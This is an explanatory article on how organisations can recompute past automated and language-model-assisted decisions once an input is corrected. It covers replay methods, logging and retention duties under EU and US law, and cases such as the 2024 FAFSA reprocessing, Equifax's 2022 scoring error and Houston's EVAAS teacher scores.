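# Recomputing past AI decisions on corrected inputs

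## What it means to recompute a past decision

Recomputing a past decision means working out what an automated system would have decided if an incorrect fact behind the decision had been right. Public offices, banks and insurers use software to decide on grants, loans and claims, and people who find a wrong figure in their file may appeal or complain. They often do so months later, when the organisation may have changed the rule, the program or the model. Recomputing is harder if a large language model, a program that generates text in response to written instructions, supplied part of the decision, and harder still if another company runs that model.

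In an invented example, a housing office refuses a grant on 3 March 2026. To qualify, the applicant's rent had to be at least 0.40 of their income, and their letter had to show hardship. The office's program checks the first condition by dividing rent by income. For the second, it sends the letter, along with the income and the ratio on file, to a hosted language model, which runs on a provider's machines and is accessed over the internet. The model returns "hardship shown" or "hardship not shown" with a short reason. An official sees the results of both checks and signs the decision.

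The file gave the applicant's income as 2,900 euros instead of 2,090 because a clerk had swapped two digits. Rent was 1,045 euros, so the program computed a ratio of 1,045 / 2,900 = 0.36, which was below the threshold, and the model returned "hardship not shown". With the correct income, the ratio is 1,045 / 2,090 = 0.50. The appeal reaches the office on 4 December 2026, four days after the provider retired the snapshot, the version of the model that the office had used, and stopped answering requests to it. The example uses a real retirement date, 30 November 2026, which Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

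Half of the correction is arithmetic that anyone can redo nine months later, and the applicant clearly passes on rent. The grant then depends on the hardship finding, and the request that produced that finding contained the wrong income. An income of 2,900 euros is a plausible reason to doubt hardship, and nobody can tell from the stored answer whether 2,090 would have changed it. If the program had sent only the letter, the correction would not have changed the request. The office could then have kept the March finding, combined it with the new ratio, and refused the grant again without running a model.

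### How the model arrives at a finding

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at roughly 3.5 English characters for its Claude models. The prompt is the input text, here the office's instructions, the letter and the two figures. The model uses it to compute a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. The model's weights, the very large set of numbers produced by training, determine those probabilities for any given text.

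Sampling is the step in which software picks the next token using the model's probabilities. Suppose that after the word "hardship" the model gives "not" a probability of 0.6 and "shown" a probability of 0.4. Software that picks in proportion to those probabilities returns "not shown" in about six runs out of ten and the opposite finding in the other four, on the same letter. The temperature setting controls how random the picks are. Raising it evens out the probabilities, lowering it concentrates them on the most likely token, and at 0 the software always picks that token, here "not". A seed is the number from which the software starts its random picks, so the same seed should produce the same picks.

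Neither setting guarantees the same output from a hosted model. Anthropic states that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature 0, because of how the machines do arithmetic and schedule work. Cohere, another model provider, warns that updates to a model may invalidate a seed. Providers can also remove a setting, as Anthropic did in the October 2026 version of its interface, which rejects any request that specifies a temperature.

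An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. An office that had used one could have stored the weights in March and loaded them again in December. With a hosted model, the office has only a name for the weights. The safest name to use is the identifier of a snapshot, a fixed version of the model, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights behind an identifier stay the same, but the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change, which occasionally shifts the model's behaviour slightly.

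### Four operations under one word

Here *x* denotes the inputs of 3 March, and *x′* denotes the same inputs with the income corrected. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) uses Θ for the configuration, which is everything apart from the inputs that can change an output, including code, prompt, weights, settings, serving software and hardware. If *F* is the whole procedure, *F*(*x*, Θ) produced the stored result *y*. "Recomputing" *y* can mean any of four operations.

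| Operation | What runs | Question it answers for the housing office |
|---|---|---|
| Playback | Nothing; the office reads *y* from storage | What did the office decide in March, and what did the official see? |
| Replay | *F*(*x*, Θ), for comparison with *y* | Does the March system, given 2,900 euros, still return the March result? |
| Corrected rerun | *F*(*x′*, Θ) | What would the March system have returned on 2,090 euros? |
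| Fresh decision | *F*(*x′*, Θ′), with today's configuration Θ′, or a human reviewer | What does the office decide about this applicant now? |

Playback takes little compute, and it still works after the provider has retired the model. On 4 December the office can show what the model returned on 3 March, and anyone who compares the stored income with a payslip will spot the swapped digits. Suzuki points out that stored outputs preserve what the system produced, but cannot show that the system still produces it or which later changes would alter it.

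The corrected rerun and the fresh decision are easy to confuse because both use the right income and yield a new result. Suppose the office had raised the rent threshold to 0.55 in July. An applicant with a ratio of 0.50 passes in the corrected rerun, which uses the earlier threshold, but fails in a fresh decision, which uses the July one. If the grant would have paid out from March, the office needs the corrected rerun, because it gives the answer for March.

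A human reviewer could also apply the March rule to the March facts and judge the letter directly. That may well be the better remedy for the applicant, but it establishes what the right decision was, not what the system would have decided. The model might have missed hardship that any reviewer would have found in the letter, whether it was given the wrong income or the corrected one. An office that has to explain whether its data error caused the refusal needs the corrected rerun.

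Published work uses "replay" for several of these operations, so the word alone doesn't tell a buyer what a logging product does. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) uses it to mean repeating an execution under a stated configuration and comparing the result with the retained records, which is replay in the table's sense. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that, during "replay", takes the model's recorded answers from a log whenever a request matches an earlier one. This reruns the program around the model but not the model itself, so for the hardship finding it is playback. The paper treats a successful strict replay as proof that the run is reproducible. It does prove this for the surrounding program, but not for the model, which might answer differently if run again.

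*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recorder for AI agents, programs in which a model takes several steps and uses tools. The recorder's documentation sets out what each of its five replay modes guarantees. Three modes run nothing, including "exact", which only reports whether a recording would be eligible for an exact rerun. The "mocked" mode reruns the program using the stored model answers. The "intervention" mode, still experimental, substitutes changed values and comes closest to a corrected rerun. Sending the same prompt to a hosted model a month later is, in Seyedkazemi Ardebili's view, a new experiment.

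Another combination, *F*(*x*, Θ′), runs today's system on the old, uncorrected inputs. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) calls this re-execution and separates it from historical replay, which reconstructs a decision under the policy version in force at the time. Re-execution helps a developer check whether an update changed old results, but it does nothing for the applicant. Asking a model in December why the office refused in March doesn't help the applicant either. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) classes inventing a rationale afterward as a different operation from replay.

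### Why a replay has to come first

Suppose the office had acted in early November, while the model snapshot was still available. It sends the March request again with an income of 2,090 in place of 2,900, and the model returns "hardship shown". The swapped digits may have lost the applicant the grant, but the result could also come from something else that changed over the eight months, such as a prompt template that a colleague edited or serving software that the provider updated. To tell these causes apart, the office has to send the request once more with the wrong income. If that returns "not shown", as in March, the income is the only apparent difference left to explain the new result. If it returns "shown", the system no longer behaves as it did in March, and the corrected result is no evidence about the effect of the income.

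ZenML's *Replay a failure and fork it*, a guide to software for rerunning AI agents, divides this into three sessions: the original run, an unchanged reproduction, and a fork with one thing changed. If the reproduction fails, the guide tells users to stop, because no fork from it can be trusted. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, derives the same condition from causal theory. To measure what one step contributed to an outcome, an investigator has to restore the exact state from which the system took that step, so everything else depends on faithful replay. Without a record of the configuration, the investigator cannot diagnose a failed replay. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), an auditor in this position who gets a different answer cannot tell whether sampling, a changed model version or a changed input produced it.

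A single matching replay is weak evidence when a system's output varies by chance. If the March system returns "not shown" nine times in ten whatever the income, one replay followed by one corrected rerun will come out as "not shown" and then "shown" in 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of attempts, and the office will wrongly credit the correction with the change. Several runs on each side reduce this risk. They also reveal instability, though slowly. Khatchadourian calculates that three independent runs of such a system all agree 73% of the time, and eight runs about 43%. Shah therefore reports how often a replay matches, and compares distributions of outcomes where a stricter method would compare single results. That seems right for hosted models, where exact repetition isn't available.

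The office also has to decide what counts as a match. A rerun may return the same finding, such as "hardship not shown", for a different reason. Suzuki compares repeated assessments in two layers, one for substance (the label and the files and passages cited) and one for the exact text. Where the grant depends only on the finding, agreement on the finding may be enough. If the official relied on the stated reason when signing, the reason has to match too, at least in substance. It is better for the office to choose the standard before rerunning anything, because afterwards it may be tempted to pick whichever one the result meets.

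### What the office has to recover

For a replay and a corrected rerun the office needs six things as they stood on 3 March.

1. The inputs: the letter, the rent, and both incomes. The replay needs the wrong figure and the corrected rerun the right one, and the right one is the applicant's income in March, whatever it has become since. A hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, will show that a document has changed. As Khatchadourian notes, it cannot explain the change to someone who no longer has the content.

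2. The data transformations, meaning every step between the file and the prompt, and between the model's answer and the recorded finding. Rounding is one. A ratio of 0.396 fails the threshold, but a program that rounds to two decimals first turns it into 0.40 and lets it pass. If the letter came on paper, text-recognition software converted it, and another version of that software might read a smudged line differently. The program that extracts a finding from the model's answer needs the same care. In Khatchadourian's experiments, when that program could not find a permitted decision in the answer, it filled in a default label, and the logs did not distinguish defaults from real answers. If the housing office's program worked that way with "not shown" as its default, the refusal might never have come from the model at all.

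3. The model, by its exact identifier. For some older Claude models Anthropic also accepts shorter aliases that point to the newest dated snapshot, so a record that holds only the alias does not settle which weights ran. The office should note the route as well, that is, whether it reached the model through the provider's own interface or through a cloud platform. Some providers return more. OpenAI offers a "system fingerprint", an identifier for the combination of weights, infrastructure and other configuration behind a response.

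4. The settings and the prompt. Khatchadourian advises recording the settings the program requested together with those it actually sent, and the study's own logs explain why: they recorded a temperature of zero for requests to Anthropic's models that had in fact left temperature out. The prompt belongs in the office's own storage. Customers of OpenAI could keep reusable prompts on the provider's side, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* scheduled that service to shut down on 30 November 2026, the very day on which the model in the housing case disappears.

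5. The decision rule in force on the day: the 0.40 threshold, the requirement that both conditions hold, and any exceptions.

6. The human step. The official may have read the letter, overruled the model on some other point, or signed without looking. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* asks that a decision record include the authorisation and any human approval or override. No one can rerun an official, so this part allows only playback or a fresh decision. The most that the office can restore is what the official had on the screen.

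The office may well hold all six in different places and still fail, because nothing connects this applicant's letter to the prompt version, snapshot and signature that went with it. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* describes a similar hypothetical case. A firm uses an AI tool to rank customer complaints, and a reviewer asks why one complaint got a low priority. The firm can provide an ethics statement and a governance chart, but it has no timestamped record linking the input, the system's output, any human review and the final routing, so the reviewer has to infer the reason.

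## What laws and regulators require to be kept

European and North American laws require organisations to keep certain records, correct wrong personal data and, in many cases, let people appeal to a human. None of the laws and guidelines covered here requires anyone to rerun an old system, on either the original input or a corrected one, though a few come close. Several retention requirements are also so short or narrow that an organisation could comply fully and still have nothing to rerun.

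### Logs under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and access to essential services. A public office's system for deciding housing grants probably belongs there, even if an official signs the decisions. Kowalski (2026) reports in *AI Act* that the European Commission's draft guidelines classify systems only by their intended purpose, whether or not a human takes part. The Act exempts some preparatory tasks that do not materially influence the outcome, so the office could argue that the model only prepares the official's assessment. That argument looks weak when the model's finding settles one of the two conditions for the grant.

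The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or has it developed and puts it into service under their own name, from the deployer, who uses the system. A housing office that wrote its own program around a hosted model is both provider and deployer, and the company that runs the model supplies a component.

Under the logging duty on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, follow the system after it reaches the market, and monitor it in use. Helping one person contest one decision is not among these purposes. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. Those logs must record the times of use, the database, the input that led to a match, and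 the people who verified the result. They need not include the model version, or the input to a search that wrongly found no match.

Article 12 does not expressly oblige the housing office to log its prompt, the snapshot identifier or the temperature. A regulator could argue that logging them is part of the traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" of a grants system. Technical standards may eventually settle the question, but they are late.

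Providers must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for deployers. Other law, especially data protection law, can change this minimum, and banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law requires. The housing applicant appealed on 4 December against a decision of 3 March 2026, so an office that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted them on 3 September, three months before the appeal. A reasonable reading of "appropriate" is at least as long as people have to appeal, but the Act does not specify this.

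Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's own control. That includes what the office's program writes to its own disks, but the model company controls any record of the hardware and serving software behind a response. Article 25(4) gives the office some leverage over the company. As amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, it requires the provider of a high-risk system and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, and the amendment adds fines for breaches. This leverage extends only as far as the office's own duties, and since the office has no duty to rerun anything, Article 25(4) does not require the supplier to keep a retired snapshot running.

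If the office buys a finished grants product from the company that made the model, the EU's AI Office supervises that company. The Omnibus allows the AI Office to order the company to retain the data and documents the regulator needs to check compliance, but such an order gives the applicant no right to a rerun.

Article 18 requires providers to keep the technical documentation much longer than the logs, for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. In 2035 an inspector could still read how the office designed its system, long after all records of what the system received about this applicant were gone.

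### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

Most of these duties are not yet in force. The Act originally set a date of 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027 for the classification rules and the duties in Articles 12, 19 and 26. For AI in regulated products, which Annex I covers, the date is now 2 August 2028. Legislators said the delay was needed because standards and national authorities were not ready. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) records that the Commission proposed the change in November 2025 and that Parliament and Council both adopted it in June 2026.

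The high-risk rules apply to a system put into service before their start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The housing office could therefore run its March 2026 system unchanged until then without the logs that Article 12 describes, and a private lender's unchanged system has no deadline. But a system that depends on a hosted model is hard to leave unchanged, because the office has to replace the model once its provider retires it. Whether that replacement counts as a significant change in design will matter a great deal to lenders, and the Omnibus's recital on the subject doesn't settle it.

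Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation, but it is unclear whether anyone can use it before December 2027. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask the deployer to explain the part that an Annex III system played in a decision and the main elements of that decision, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article is outside the chapter that the Omnibus postponed, so it applies from the general date of 2 August 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the same date. But the right depends on the system being high-risk, and the rules that make a system high-risk start only in December 2027.

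Playback would probably satisfy Article 86 in the housing case. From stored records the office can explain that its program computed a ratio of 0.36, that the model assessed the letter and returned "hardship not shown", and that an official signed. The applicant would see the income of 2,900 euros and spot the error. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Spotting a wrong figure is enough to start a challenge, but it doesn't show whether the model's finding depended on that figure.

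### Correcting data and contesting decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to the March decision. Article 16 entitles people to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected without undue delay. The organisation has one month to respond to a request, and can take two more for complex cases. If a request is made on 4 December 2026, the office must therefore respond and correct the figure in the file to 2,090 euros by 4 January 2027, or by 4 March if it extends the deadline.

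It is less clear what happens to the finding "hardship not shown", which is also personal data. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an accountancy exam, the EU Court of Justice held that a candidate's answers and the examiner's comments are the candidate's personal data. The Court did not think candidates could use the right of correction to fix wrong answers after the exam, but it accepted that the data would be inaccurate if, for instance, someone had mixed up the scripts and credited the candidate with another person's answers. If a model made its finding using somebody else's income, the error looks more like the mixed-up script than the wrong answer. Even then, the office could mark the finding as unreliable and have a person decide again, because Article 16 does not prescribe a method for producing a better one.

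Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where an organisation may make such decisions on the basis of a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The word "solely" seems to exclude the housing office's decisions, because an official signs them. But in *SCHUFA* (2023) the Court treated a credit agency's score as an automated decision in its own right because the lender drew strongly on it. If officials nearly always sign what the model returns, the same reasoning may well apply to the model's finding.

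### A court on how different data would have changed the result

The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind automated decisions. The Court considered how far this right extends in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit check, even though her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). She wanted to know how the credit agency had reached its assessment.

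According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The organisation must describe the procedure and principles it applied so that the person can see which of their data it used and how. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* reports the passage closest to a corrected rerun, in which the Court held that it could be appropriate to inform the person how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result.

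The duty is to give an intelligible explanation. Describing the effect of different data is one way to do this, but the Court did not make it compulsory. This is easy for the arithmetic part of the housing decision. With rent of 1,045 euros and a threshold of 0.40, the applicant passes at any income up to 1,045 / 0.40 = 2,612.50 euros, and the office can state that in its refusal. The hardship finding has no such formula. To find out at what income the model would have found hardship, the office would have to send it the letter with a range of incomes while the snapshot was still available. An office that wants to offer this kind of explanation would do best to run the variations in March, when it makes the decision.

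Companies often object that their scoring method is a trade secret, but the Court did not accept this as a reason to disclose nothing. An organisation that relies on secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the organisation's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in access. This may not help much with a hosted model, since the organisation using it has no weights or serving records to hand over.

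Article 22 may change, because the Commission proposed a second regulation alongside the Omnibus on AI that would amend the GDPR. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticises the draft for moving Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* lists two committees as jointly responsible for the file. In August 2026, Kowalski wrote that a committee decision was still pending and expected further negotiations between the institutions. The GDPR changes were then still only a proposal, whereas the postponed AI Act dates are law.

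### Credit, employment and privacy rules in the United States

American credit law sharply separates the facts from the decision. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that rejects an applicant because of a credit report must name the agency that supplied it and tell the applicant about the right to dispute its contents. The agency must investigate free of charge, generally within 30 days, and correct or delete anything it finds inaccurate or cannot verify. The consumer can also have the agency notify those who received the report in the previous six months.

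None of this makes the lender reconsider. In practice, the consumer applies again with a corrected file and gets a new decision from whatever system the lender uses by then. If the lender has since tightened its rules, the consumer may be denied for a new reason and never learn whether the original error caused the first denial.

Regulation B, the federal equal-credit regulation, requires lenders to keep records of consumer credit applications for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision. These records include the application, other recorded information the lender used to evaluate it, and the stated reasons for any refusal. The reasons must be specific and give the principal grounds. For business credit, the retention period is usually 12 months.

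That rule is probably the best one here for someone who wants a corrected rerun, because it covers the inputs and lasts a fairly long time. But it is meant to let regulators check for discrimination, and it does not clearly cover a prompt template, settings or model weights. It also does not keep a hosted model available. The snapshot in the housing example is dated 29 September 2025 and became unavailable 14 months later, when a lender that used it would still have had most of its retention period left.

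California's employment rules are more explicit about AI. Since October 2025, they have required employers to keep for four years any data that an automated decision system used or produced. California's privacy law, which covers larger businesses but not public offices, gives consumers a right to correct inaccurate personal information. Businesses must keep records of consumers' requests and their own responses for 24 months. Regulations under that law add a right to opt out of automated technology in significant decisions such as lending and housing, and businesses that already use it have until 1 January 2027 to comply. In many cases, a business need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision.

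Colorado's AI act, SB 24-205, went furthest toward combining a right to correct data with a right to appeal. As enacted in 2024, it required deployers of high-risk systems to give people the reasons for an adverse decision, a chance to correct wrong personal data the system had processed, and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. It did not give people the right to have the system process the corrected data. Deployers also had to keep their impact assessments for at least three years after they last used the system. The legislature later postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026, and debate over rewriting the act continued, so the current statute may differ.

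### Rules for banks and medicines

Rules for banks and medicine makers focus on whether a system works reliably, and mostly leave individual complaints to other laws. Canada's banking supervisor, OSFI, published its guideline E-23 on model risk in September 2025, effective 1 May 2027. Under the guideline, OSFI expects federally regulated banks and insurers to keep an inventory of their models, including those from outside suppliers, and to document them throughout their use. These records would help a bank establish which model it used on a given day, but the guideline gives customers no right to correction or a rerun.

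Two provisions of 21 CFR Part 11, the US Food and Drug Administration's rules on electronic records, would suit the housing office well. One requires organisations to validate their systems for accuracy, reliability and "consistent intended performance". The other requires a time-stamped audit trail in which changes must not obscure what the record contained before. Under such a rule, the clerk who corrects 2,900 to 2,090 leaves both figures in the file, so the office can replay the decision with the first and rerun it with the second. Organisations must keep the audit trail for as long as the record itself, and other rules set that period. Suzuki gives at least ten years for medical device records.

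Suzuki, whose study tests whether language models can prepare device assessments reproducibly, states that byte-for-byte reproducibility is not a regulatory requirement. On this view, "consistent intended performance" does not require identical output every time.

The strictest text is Annex 22, a draft addition to the European Commission's guide to good manufacturing practice for medicines, on which the Commission consulted in July 2025. It covers only models that do not learn during use and that give identical outputs for identical inputs, so a hosted model whose answers vary would not qualify. The draft would also keep generative AI and large language models out of critical manufacturing applications. A manufacturer with a qualifying image classifier could replay a past decision if it had stored the model and the image, because the model's outputs are repeatable, but the draft does not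 require a replay.

| Text | Records to keep | For how long | Right to correct data | Duty to rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6); from 2 December 2027 for Annex III | Automatic logs | At least 6 months | None | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 18; same start | Technical documentation | 10 years | None | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 86; start disputable | No list of its own | No period | None; explanation only | No |
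| GDPR | No fixed list | No minimum; deletion once the purpose ends | Yes, and a right to contest solely automated decisions | No; C-203/22 mentions the effect of different data as a possible explanation |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | No rule for the lender's decision system | No period | Yes; agency generally has 30 days | No |
| Regulation B | Application, information used, reasons | 25 months; usually 12 for business credit | None | No |
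| 21 CFR Part 11 | Electronic records and audit trail | As long as the underlying record | None for individuals | No; validation for consistent performance |
| California employment rules | Data that the system used or produced | 4 years | None in these rules | No |
| California privacy rules | Consumer requests and responses | 24 months | Yes | No; human appeal in some cases |
| Colorado SB 24-205, as enacted | Impact assessments | 3 years after last use | Yes, with appeal | No |
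| OSFI E-23; from 1 May 2027 | Model inventory and documentation | No fixed number of years | None | No |
| Draft EU Annex 22 | Records of the model and its testing | Under the wider manufacturing rules | None | No; same input must give same output |

The GDPR limits how long organisations may store personal data. This limit is in tension with almost all the other requirements in the table, so an organisation that keeps inputs for a rerun needs a reason it can defend.

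### What a human reviewer can do without a rerun

Where these laws let a person challenge the decision itself, another person usually reviews it. This makes sense for a legislature, which wants a remedy that works whether the decision came from a spreadsheet, a scoring formula or a language model. Human review also remains possible after a provider has retired a model.

On 4 December the housing office's reviewer needs the letter, the rent, the correct income for March and the March rule. The reviewer can award the grant from March without the snapshot, the settings or the prompt. This is all most applicants want.

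The reviewer has to actually reconsider the case. Suzuki notes that even expert users tend to rely too heavily on automated suggestions, and the reviewer's file contains the model's suggestion, "hardship not shown", with a reason based on the wrong income. It would be sensible for the reviewer to read the letter and write down a view before opening the model's answer. The reviewer also needs authority to reverse the decision and has to record the reasons.

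Even a careful review doesn't establish whether the swapped digits caused the refusal, so the office doesn't know whether to retrain its clerks or replace its model.

The gap also matters when an applicant seeks compensation beyond the grant. Article 82 of the GDPR entitles people to compensation for damage that a breach caused, so an applicant who lost a flat while waiting may have to show that the wrong income figure caused the refusal. A reviewer's opinion that the grant was due in March is useful evidence, but the office could still reply that the model would have refused anyway. A court would then have to decide how much weight to give that reply when the office can no longer test it.

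Scale is the other difficulty. If the wrong figures had come from a faulty import instead of one clerk, they might have affected 400 applications. The office could recalculate 400 ratios in seconds, but reading 400 letters at 20 minutes each would take about 133 hours. If it reviewed only the cases of people who appealed, everyone else would keep a finding based on the wrong income. If the March model were still available, the office could run all 400 letters through it twice, once with the wrong incomes and once with the corrected ones, and have reviewers start with the cases where the answers differed.

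## Cases in which a disputed decision had to be recomputed

A mass recomputation like the one facing the housing office with its 400 letters has happened in US student aid, on a far larger scale. American students apply for government aid with a single form, the FAFSA (Free Application for Federal Student Aid). The US Department of Education's system calculates a number, the Student Aid Index, from the family's answers and tax data and sends it to the colleges, which use it to set their aid offers. A lower index means more aid.

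In March 2024 the Department admitted that the system had left out some of the data needed to calculate the index for dependent students with assets. Inside Higher Ed reported that about 200,000 of the 1.5 million forms processed by then, or 13%, had a wrong index. The Department called this a "vendor issue" in a bulletin preserved in SUNY Canton's *Update on 2024-25 FAFSA from U.S. Department of Education* (2024).

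Within days, college aid officers noticed another error. Education tax credits in the tax agency's data did not always match the family's tax return. This affected about 15% of applications, according to *FSA Releases Details on Three Additional Issues With FAFSA Applicant Records*, published by NASFAA, the aid officers' association.

The two faults need different repairs. In the asset error, the program mishandled correct family data, so rerunning the same program on them would have returned the same wrong index. The Department had to run the original inputs through repaired code. With the tax credits, an input was wrong, so replacing it is close to a rerun on corrected inputs. NASFAA's *ED Releases Details on Reprocessing ISIRs, FAFSA Student Corrections* reports the Department's April estimate that about 10% of all forms had errors from the processing system and roughly twice as many had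 errors in the tax data. Some forms had both.

### Which records to rerun, and whose result counts

The US Department of Education first planned to reprocess aid records with tax-credit errors only if the correction would help the student. That would have covered about 5% of forms and left another 10% with a known error in the student's favour. Days later, Federal Student Aid, the office that runs the aid programmes, promised in *Reprocessing ISIRs with Known Data Issues and Resolution of Access Issues* (2024) to reprocess every affected record because colleges had asked it to. Colleges could still use the original record if it gave the student more aid.

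This protected students whose families had already planned around an offer. It also meant that two families with the same finances could receive different amounts, depending on whether an error had favoured one of them and how the college chose to handle it.

The Department sent colleges one list of records with known errors and another of records without any, so that they could go ahead with the second list. Federal Student Aid's *Summary of Department Reprocessing of 2024-25 FAFSA Records* (2024) explains the rest of the procedure. Staff had first flagged every record that an error might have affected, but did not rerun those whose results they found would stay the same. Each rerun added a new transaction to the student's record with the letter P, for reprocessing, and a two-digit reason code: 05 for the asset error, 06 for corrected tax data. A college could therefore compare the old and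 new results and see the main reason for the difference. Because a transaction has room for only one code, a student whose record had both errors could not tell from it how much each had changed the result.

A small number of records could not be rerun until the student provided the family's size. The index was blank because that information was missing, and no repair to the program could supply it.

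By May 2024 the Department had sent out records from about 9.7 million forms, but the reruns continued. In September, after the award year had begun, Federal Student Aid's *Reprocessing of 2024–25 FAFSA Records to Address Conflicting Information* (2024) announced two more errors. In May 2025, Federal Student Aid (2025) still listed reasons why it could not resolve some records, and it let colleges pay affected students late. Recomputation took more than a year even though the Department held the inputs, controlled the formula, and could recompute each student's index separately, since one family's index does not depend on another's.

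### A wrong date in a credit-scoring server

Equifax, a large US credit agency, could also recompute its results in bulk, but other companies had already used them. On 17 March 2022 it changed the code on a scoring server. For the next three weeks, some scoring models calculated date-based facts about people, such as whether they had ever been 60 days late on a credit card, from a fixed date instead of the current one. These findings come from the *Consent Order* (2025) of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator. Equifax accepted the order without admitting the findings.

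If a fixed date were a year too early, a payment missed 23 months ago would count as 11 months old, and a model that penalises recent trouble more heavily would give the person a lower score. According to the CFPB, Equifax had put "test code" into a live server. A fixed date is a mistake in live scoring, but it keeps test results repeatable. A replay needs one for the same reason, so an office that reruns a March decision in December has to set the clock back to March.

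By Equifax's own analysis, the error lowered more than 600,000 people's scores by at least 10 points, and 139,000 of them lost 25 points or more. Few of them could have discovered this themselves. The right to dispute a credit report covers the information in the file, which could be accurate even though the calculation was wrong. Equifax fixed the error on 8 April.

Lenders had bought the wrong scores in the meantime. Suppose a lender required 660 points, and Equifax sold it a score of 655 for someone who should have had 668. Equifax can recompute the score, but only the lender can determine whether its system would have approved the loan, and only if it has its rule and the rest of the application as they stood in spring 2022. The CFPB likewise found only that thousands of people "may have been offered less favorable credit terms". Its order came in January 2025, 33 months after the error.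 Under the 25-month retention rule for consumer credit, a lender that refused someone in early April 2022 could usually have discarded the file by mid-2024.

A second coding error that March duplicated debts in 46,400 people's files. Equifax repaired the code on 12 April, but the repair did not correct existing files, and the company was still removing duplicates in November. During the cleanup it found 10,000 older duplicates.

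The rest of the order concerns how Equifax handled disputes, which then ran at about 765,000 a month. Staff had to reconstruct the result of an earlier dispute from several systems with limited information. In some cases Equifax had deleted an item without keeping any trace of it, so nothing stopped the same wrong item from coming back. The CFPB ordered the company to keep a single record of each dispute for three years, with what the consumer and the lender had sent, every change to the file, and the outcome, and to let staff search these records in bulk. These records contain a good part of a decision record, but not the version of the scoring code. The CFPB also fined Equifax $15 million for the failures as a whole.

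### Scores that depend on other people's data

From 2011 the school district in Houston, Texas, rated teachers partly by a statistical score of how much their students' test results had grown. Teachers with low scores could lose their jobs, and for some years the score made up half of a teacher's appraisal. The software company SAS calculated it with its EVAAS system. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) quotes the district's explanation to teachers of why it would not recalculate an individual score. The district said that changing one teacher's information would mean rerunning the analysis for the whole district. It would have to pay SAS again, and the new run might change every other teacher's report.

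The second reason is that EVAAS compares the growth of a teacher's students with an average, so correcting one teacher's data can change another teacher's score. In a simplified version with four teachers, their students gained 4, 6, 9 and 13 points. The average is 8, so the third teacher is 1 point above it. If a correction shows that the first teacher's students really gained 8 points, the average rises to 9. The third teacher is then no longer above average, even though that teacher's own data hasn't changed.

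The effect shrinks quickly with more teachers. Among 10,000 teachers, the same 4-point correction would move the average by 0.0004, and EVAAS used a statewide average. By that arithmetic, a single correction would make no noticeable difference to most teachers, though the opinion has no figures on how far the scores would have moved. Crediting a whole class to the wrong teacher would matter more, because correcting the mistake would directly change two teachers' scores. Small changes can also matter near the boundary between two ratings. The district sorted teachers into five ratings, and the teachers' expert pointed out that scores of –2.01 and –1.99 fall into different ones although there is no meaningful difference between them.

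In a system like this, it takes less work to correct one person's data and score them against the old average, leaving everyone else's result unchanged. This will nearly always give the same answer as a full rerun for a single error, but it may not for an error that affected hundreds of people, because the old average is itself wrong. The housing office hardly faces this choice, because its threshold of 0.40 is the same whoever else applies. If it had ranked applicants by need and paid the first 100, correcting one refusal would push somebody else off the list, quite possibly after they had spent the money.

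### A vendor that controls the rerun

Houston could not use either method without SAS. The company treated its code as a trade secret and withheld it even from the district, which did not check the scores it received. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher would get and still failed to reproduce the scores. The court therefore never learned whether any particular teacher's score was wrong, and its concern was that the teachers had no way to find out.

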